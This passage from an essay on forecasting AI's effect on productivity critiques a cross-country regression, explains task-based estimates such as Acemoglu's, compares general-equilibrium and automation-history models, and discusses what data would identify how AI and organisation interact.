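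C is an average of three marks, for problem-solving tests, cross-disciplinary education and research collaboration. The marks for Korea and Israel are discretionary, and the rounding is inconsistent. The United States, Norway and the United Kingdom all average 2.67, but the first two receive a C of 3 and the United Kingdom receives 2.5. If Korea gets the mark its test result would earn and all the averages follow the published rounding rule, the full regression explains 81% instead of 86%, so these particular choices do not create the pattern.

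A more serious problem is that C may reflect other differences between countries. The Nordic countries, Singapore and Switzerland score highly on it, and they differ from Italy and Korea in many other ways that affect growth. Twenty observations are too few to separate the effect of C from all of these. The adoption figures also come from 2024 sources, while the growth figures cover 2018 to 2023, so much of the growth came before the AI use that is supposed to explain it.

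Shin and Kang call this evidence descriptive and propose a proper test. They predict that by 2030, at the same level of AI adoption, TFP will grow more than 1.5 percentage points a year faster in countries with high C than in countries with low C. This threshold is too low, because TFP growth in Denmark and Korea, which both have 28% adoption, already differs by 1.34 points. A better test would be whether the gap widens as AI spreads.

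A later paper, *What Capital After Labor?* (Shin, 2026), wrongly describes the 86% as variation in firm-level productivity. The regression compared countries, not firms, and a relationship between countries need not hold between firms in the same country.

### From task savings to national productivity

Forecasters cannot wait for better regressions, so most of them build up from individual tasks. Suppose AI affects tasks that account for a share s of an economy's costs and cuts the cost of each by a fraction c. Making the same output then costs 1 − s·c times as much as before, so

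TFP gain ≈ s × c

This applies Hulten's theorem. Firms also change how much of each task they use, but for small savings this hardly matters, because they were already using the cheapest mix and a small move away from it costs almost nothing.

Acemoglu's 2024 forecast for the United States is the best-known use of the rule. It estimated that about 20% of work was exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to use AI in about 23% of that work within ten years, so the share of work affected, s, was 4.6%. Experiments with writers and customer-support agents suggested labour savings of around 27%. Since labour is a little over half of costs, the saving in total costs, c, was about 14.4%. Multiplying s by c gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

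The rule is still used, although those inputs are out of date. The experiments used early ChatGPT and an assistant built on GPT-3, and the calculation held s and c fixed at values that suited those tools. The next table varies s and c.

| Assumption | s | c | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| AI pays in all the exposed work | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI pays in all the exposed work and saves twice as much | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |

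Better AI tends to raise both the savings per task and the number of tasks handed over, because larger savings make more tasks worth handing over. A forecast that updates only one of these numbers will be too low.

*Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) compares several such forecasts. Aghion and Bunel applied the same rule with more optimistic readings of the evidence and got 0.68% a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The OECD forecasts 0.4% to 1.3% a year for the United States and the United Kingdom, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI. The arithmetic is much the same in each case, so most of the difference between the forecasts comes from the values they use for s and c.

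### When savings vary or firms reorganise

Multiplying an average share by an average saving is also accurate only if firms' adoption of AI is unrelated to the size of the saving. Suppose tasks worth 10% of output would each save 5% with AI, and tasks worth another 10% would each save 45%. The average saving is 25%. If firms adopt AI in half of these tasks, multiplying the averages gives a gain of 10% × 25%, or 2.5%. But firms would sensibly choose the tasks with the larger saving, and the gain would be 4.5%.

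Experiments can cause the opposite error. Researchers tend to choose short, self-contained tasks that are easy to score, and AI often does well on these. Applying the average result from such tasks to harder work would overstate c, and Acemoglu lowered his forecast somewhat for this reason.

How a firm divides work into jobs also changes c. In the earlier example of two jobs, the same AI saved 15% of costs under the old job descriptions and 38% after the firm combined the jobs. If this held for a fifth of the economy, the forecast would be 3.0% with the old jobs and 7.6% with the combined ones. But using the larger figure for next year would ignore the time and money that reorganising takes.

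The rule also becomes less accurate when savings are large. The table compares the rule with exact results for tasks that account for 20% of costs, at two values of λ, the elasticity between tasks.

| Saving on the affected tasks | Rule | Exact gain, λ = 0.5 | Exact gain, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 56.3% | no limit |

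The rule is nearly exact for savings like those in Acemoglu's calculation, but it greatly underestimates the gain from a technology that makes some tasks almost free. Complementarity still limits that gain. With λ at 0.5, free AI in a fifth of the economy could raise productivity by at most 56%, because the other four fifths would cost as much as before.

### A forecast that lets firms choose

Lennox and Dixon replace the fixed share and saving with firms' choices in a model of the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations. Each occupation has many tasks, and firms assign each task to a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment with AI, whichever is cheapest. AI's productivity varies by task, and prices, wages and investment adjust.

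In the main simulation, workers use AI for 46.7% of tasks, AI and equipment take over 9.1%, and 44.2% are unchanged. GDP is 29.8% higher after roughly two decades. Direct productivity gains contribute 10.1 points of this, or about 0.5% a year, and almost all the rest comes from additional capital, such as equipment for automated tasks and buildings for expanding industries. Acemoglu's 0.66% refers to TFP, so it is not comparable with the GDP figure, but the direct productivity gains alone are around seven times Acemoglu's annual rate.

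Households gain proportionally less than GDP because the extra capital has to be paid for. Investment rises from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP, and consumption rises by only 16.2%. Labour's share of income falls from 60.0% to 52.4%. With a fixed workforce, these figures imply that average pay rises by about 13%, less than half as much as output.

For the question of a fixed multiplier, the most useful result is that the forecast depends much more on how many tasks have exceptionally large gains than on the elasticity between inputs. Across the simulations, the GDP gain ranges from 18.3% to 45.9%. Changing the number of these tasks more than doubles it, as the table helps to explain, while changing the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.75 alters it by only 2.6 percentage points.

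| Tasks with exceptionally large gains | With AI help | Automated | Total using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 42.5% | 6.5% | 49.0% |
| Main simulation | 46.7% | 9.1% | 55.8% |
| More | 48.4% | 11.7% | 60.1% |

The share of tasks that use AI rises by about a fifth from the first row to the last, but the GDP gain more than doubles. Two economies could therefore have similar adoption statistics and very different gains. A φ(D) based on how much AI is in use would have nearly the same value for both.

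The model also holds some things fixed. It takes AI's potential in each task from scores that a language model assigned to job descriptions, and nobody has checked those scores against actual adoption. AI does not improve during the simulation, create new tasks or speed up research. Lennox and Dixon also assume that foreign demand for Australian exports rises by 10% and that enough saving is available to finance the extra investment. If many countries tried to invest that much at once, capital would probably become more expensive.

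### Slow tasks and a misleading multiplier

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the history of automation to reach a more cautious forecast. In their model, a firm automates a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that this gap in the rate of improvement has been at least 5 percentage points a year in the US economy.

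So c depends on how long ago the switch happened. If machines improve 5% a year faster than people, the saving on a newly automated task is zero at first, 22% after five years and 39% after ten. A study that measured the saving on the day of adoption would find none, even though the long-run effect can be very large. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have had essentially no TFP growth from then until 2023.

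In the projection, automation speeds up both production and research. Output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would be if growth stayed constant, and 19% higher in 2060. The acceleration is slow because tasks are complements, so the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others. For the next 75 years, the projected path is much the same whether people eventually keep a few tasks or machines take over all of them.

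These numbers are less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks each sector had automated, and they warn that better estimates could change the results. The simulation also takes its parameters from past automation, so its forecast is too low if AI improves faster than earlier machines did or spreads through research more quickly.

Their model also exposes a trap for anyone who estimates a multiplier from national data. As in the earlier task model, the economy behaves like a CES function, and here the multipliers on labour and capital change when machines take over more tasks. Suppose machines do a share β of tasks, every worker and machine is equally good at everything it can do, and λ = 0.5. Output is then

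Y = [β²/K + (1 − β)²/L]⁻¹

and the multiplier on labour is 1/(1 − β)². With K = 2 and L = 1, the table shows what happens when β rises from 50% to 60%. The last column shows what a forecaster would predict by treating the higher labour multiplier as augmentation and leaving the multiplier on capital unchanged.

| | β = 50% | β = 60% | Forecast that assumes augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on labour | 4.00 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
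| Output | 2.67 | 2.94 | 3.51 |
| Wage | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.97 |

Labour's multiplier rises by 56% because the same workers are spread over fewer tasks, although nobody has become better at any task. The forecaster predicts that the wage will rise by 11%, but it falls by 22%. So a rise in the estimated φ over time does not show that AI is augmenting workers, and using it to predict wage changes can give the wrong sign.

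### What a fixed multiplier is good for

φ(D) is still useful because it needs only a measure of AI and a measure of output, and readers can see which assumption drives the answer. Acemoglu's forecast is easy to criticise largely because it fits on one line. When Lennox and Dixon get a different answer, finding out why means tracing thousands of prices and choices.

A fixed multiplier also works well for small changes in the workplace where it was estimated, and better than a sophisticated one from somewhere else. Suppose the well-organised firm, which has two units of AI and gains 20 points from each, is considering another tenth of a unit. If the tool, the tasks and the jobs stay the same, the firm's own history predicts a gain of about 2 points, and W does not matter because it has not changed. The regression across firms would predict 3.5 points.

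Richer models can also do worse if nobody can measure what they add. The regression on 20 countries estimates four coefficients, and the most important one is too uncertain to be useful. A forecaster who has no data on organisation may do better to use a fixed φ and publish a range to show how uncertain any single number is. The values used earlier for the two manufacturers would give a range of 1.14 to 1.96.

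The fixed version is least reliable when a firm reorganises, when a better model can do a task alone, or when several years of AI use have changed what staff can do. Each of these changes φ but may hardly affect D. These changes also matter most for forecasts of ten years or more, so the fixed version is better suited to next year's budget than to a national plan for 2040.

### Data that would identify a richer multiplier

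To separate the effect of AI from that of organisation, researchers need well-organised and poorly organised firms at both higher and lower levels of AI use. In the opening example, the second unit of AI adds 20 points in well-organised firms and 5 in poorly organised ones. The difference of 15 points is the coefficient on D·W. Ordinary data rarely contain enough well-organised firms with little AI, so the cleanest method is to randomise both the tool and the way people work with it.

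Such trials have to be large. With four equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of AI's average effect, so estimating the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many firms. To match the precision of a simple trial with 515 startups, a trial of the interaction would need about 2,060. If the interaction were half as large as the average effect, a trial would need more than 8,000 startups to detect it as reliably.

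Surveys could supply part of the evidence more cheaply. Statistical agencies could ask firms which AI systems they use, for which tasks and for how many hours, instead of only whether they use AI. The agencies could also ask who may act on the AI's advice, who checks its output and when the firm last changed its jobs. Asking before adoption matters because a firm that has done well with AI may later describe itself as well organised. Following the same firms for several years would show whether early losses turn into later gains.

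For national forecasts, the most valuable missing information is how savings vary across tasks. Researchers would have to measure ordinary and difficult work as well as the tasks on which AI does best, and repeat the measurements with new models. Records of output would have to include its quality and the time people spend checking it. Firms could also occasionally test staff without AI to see whether φ is rising only because skills are fading.
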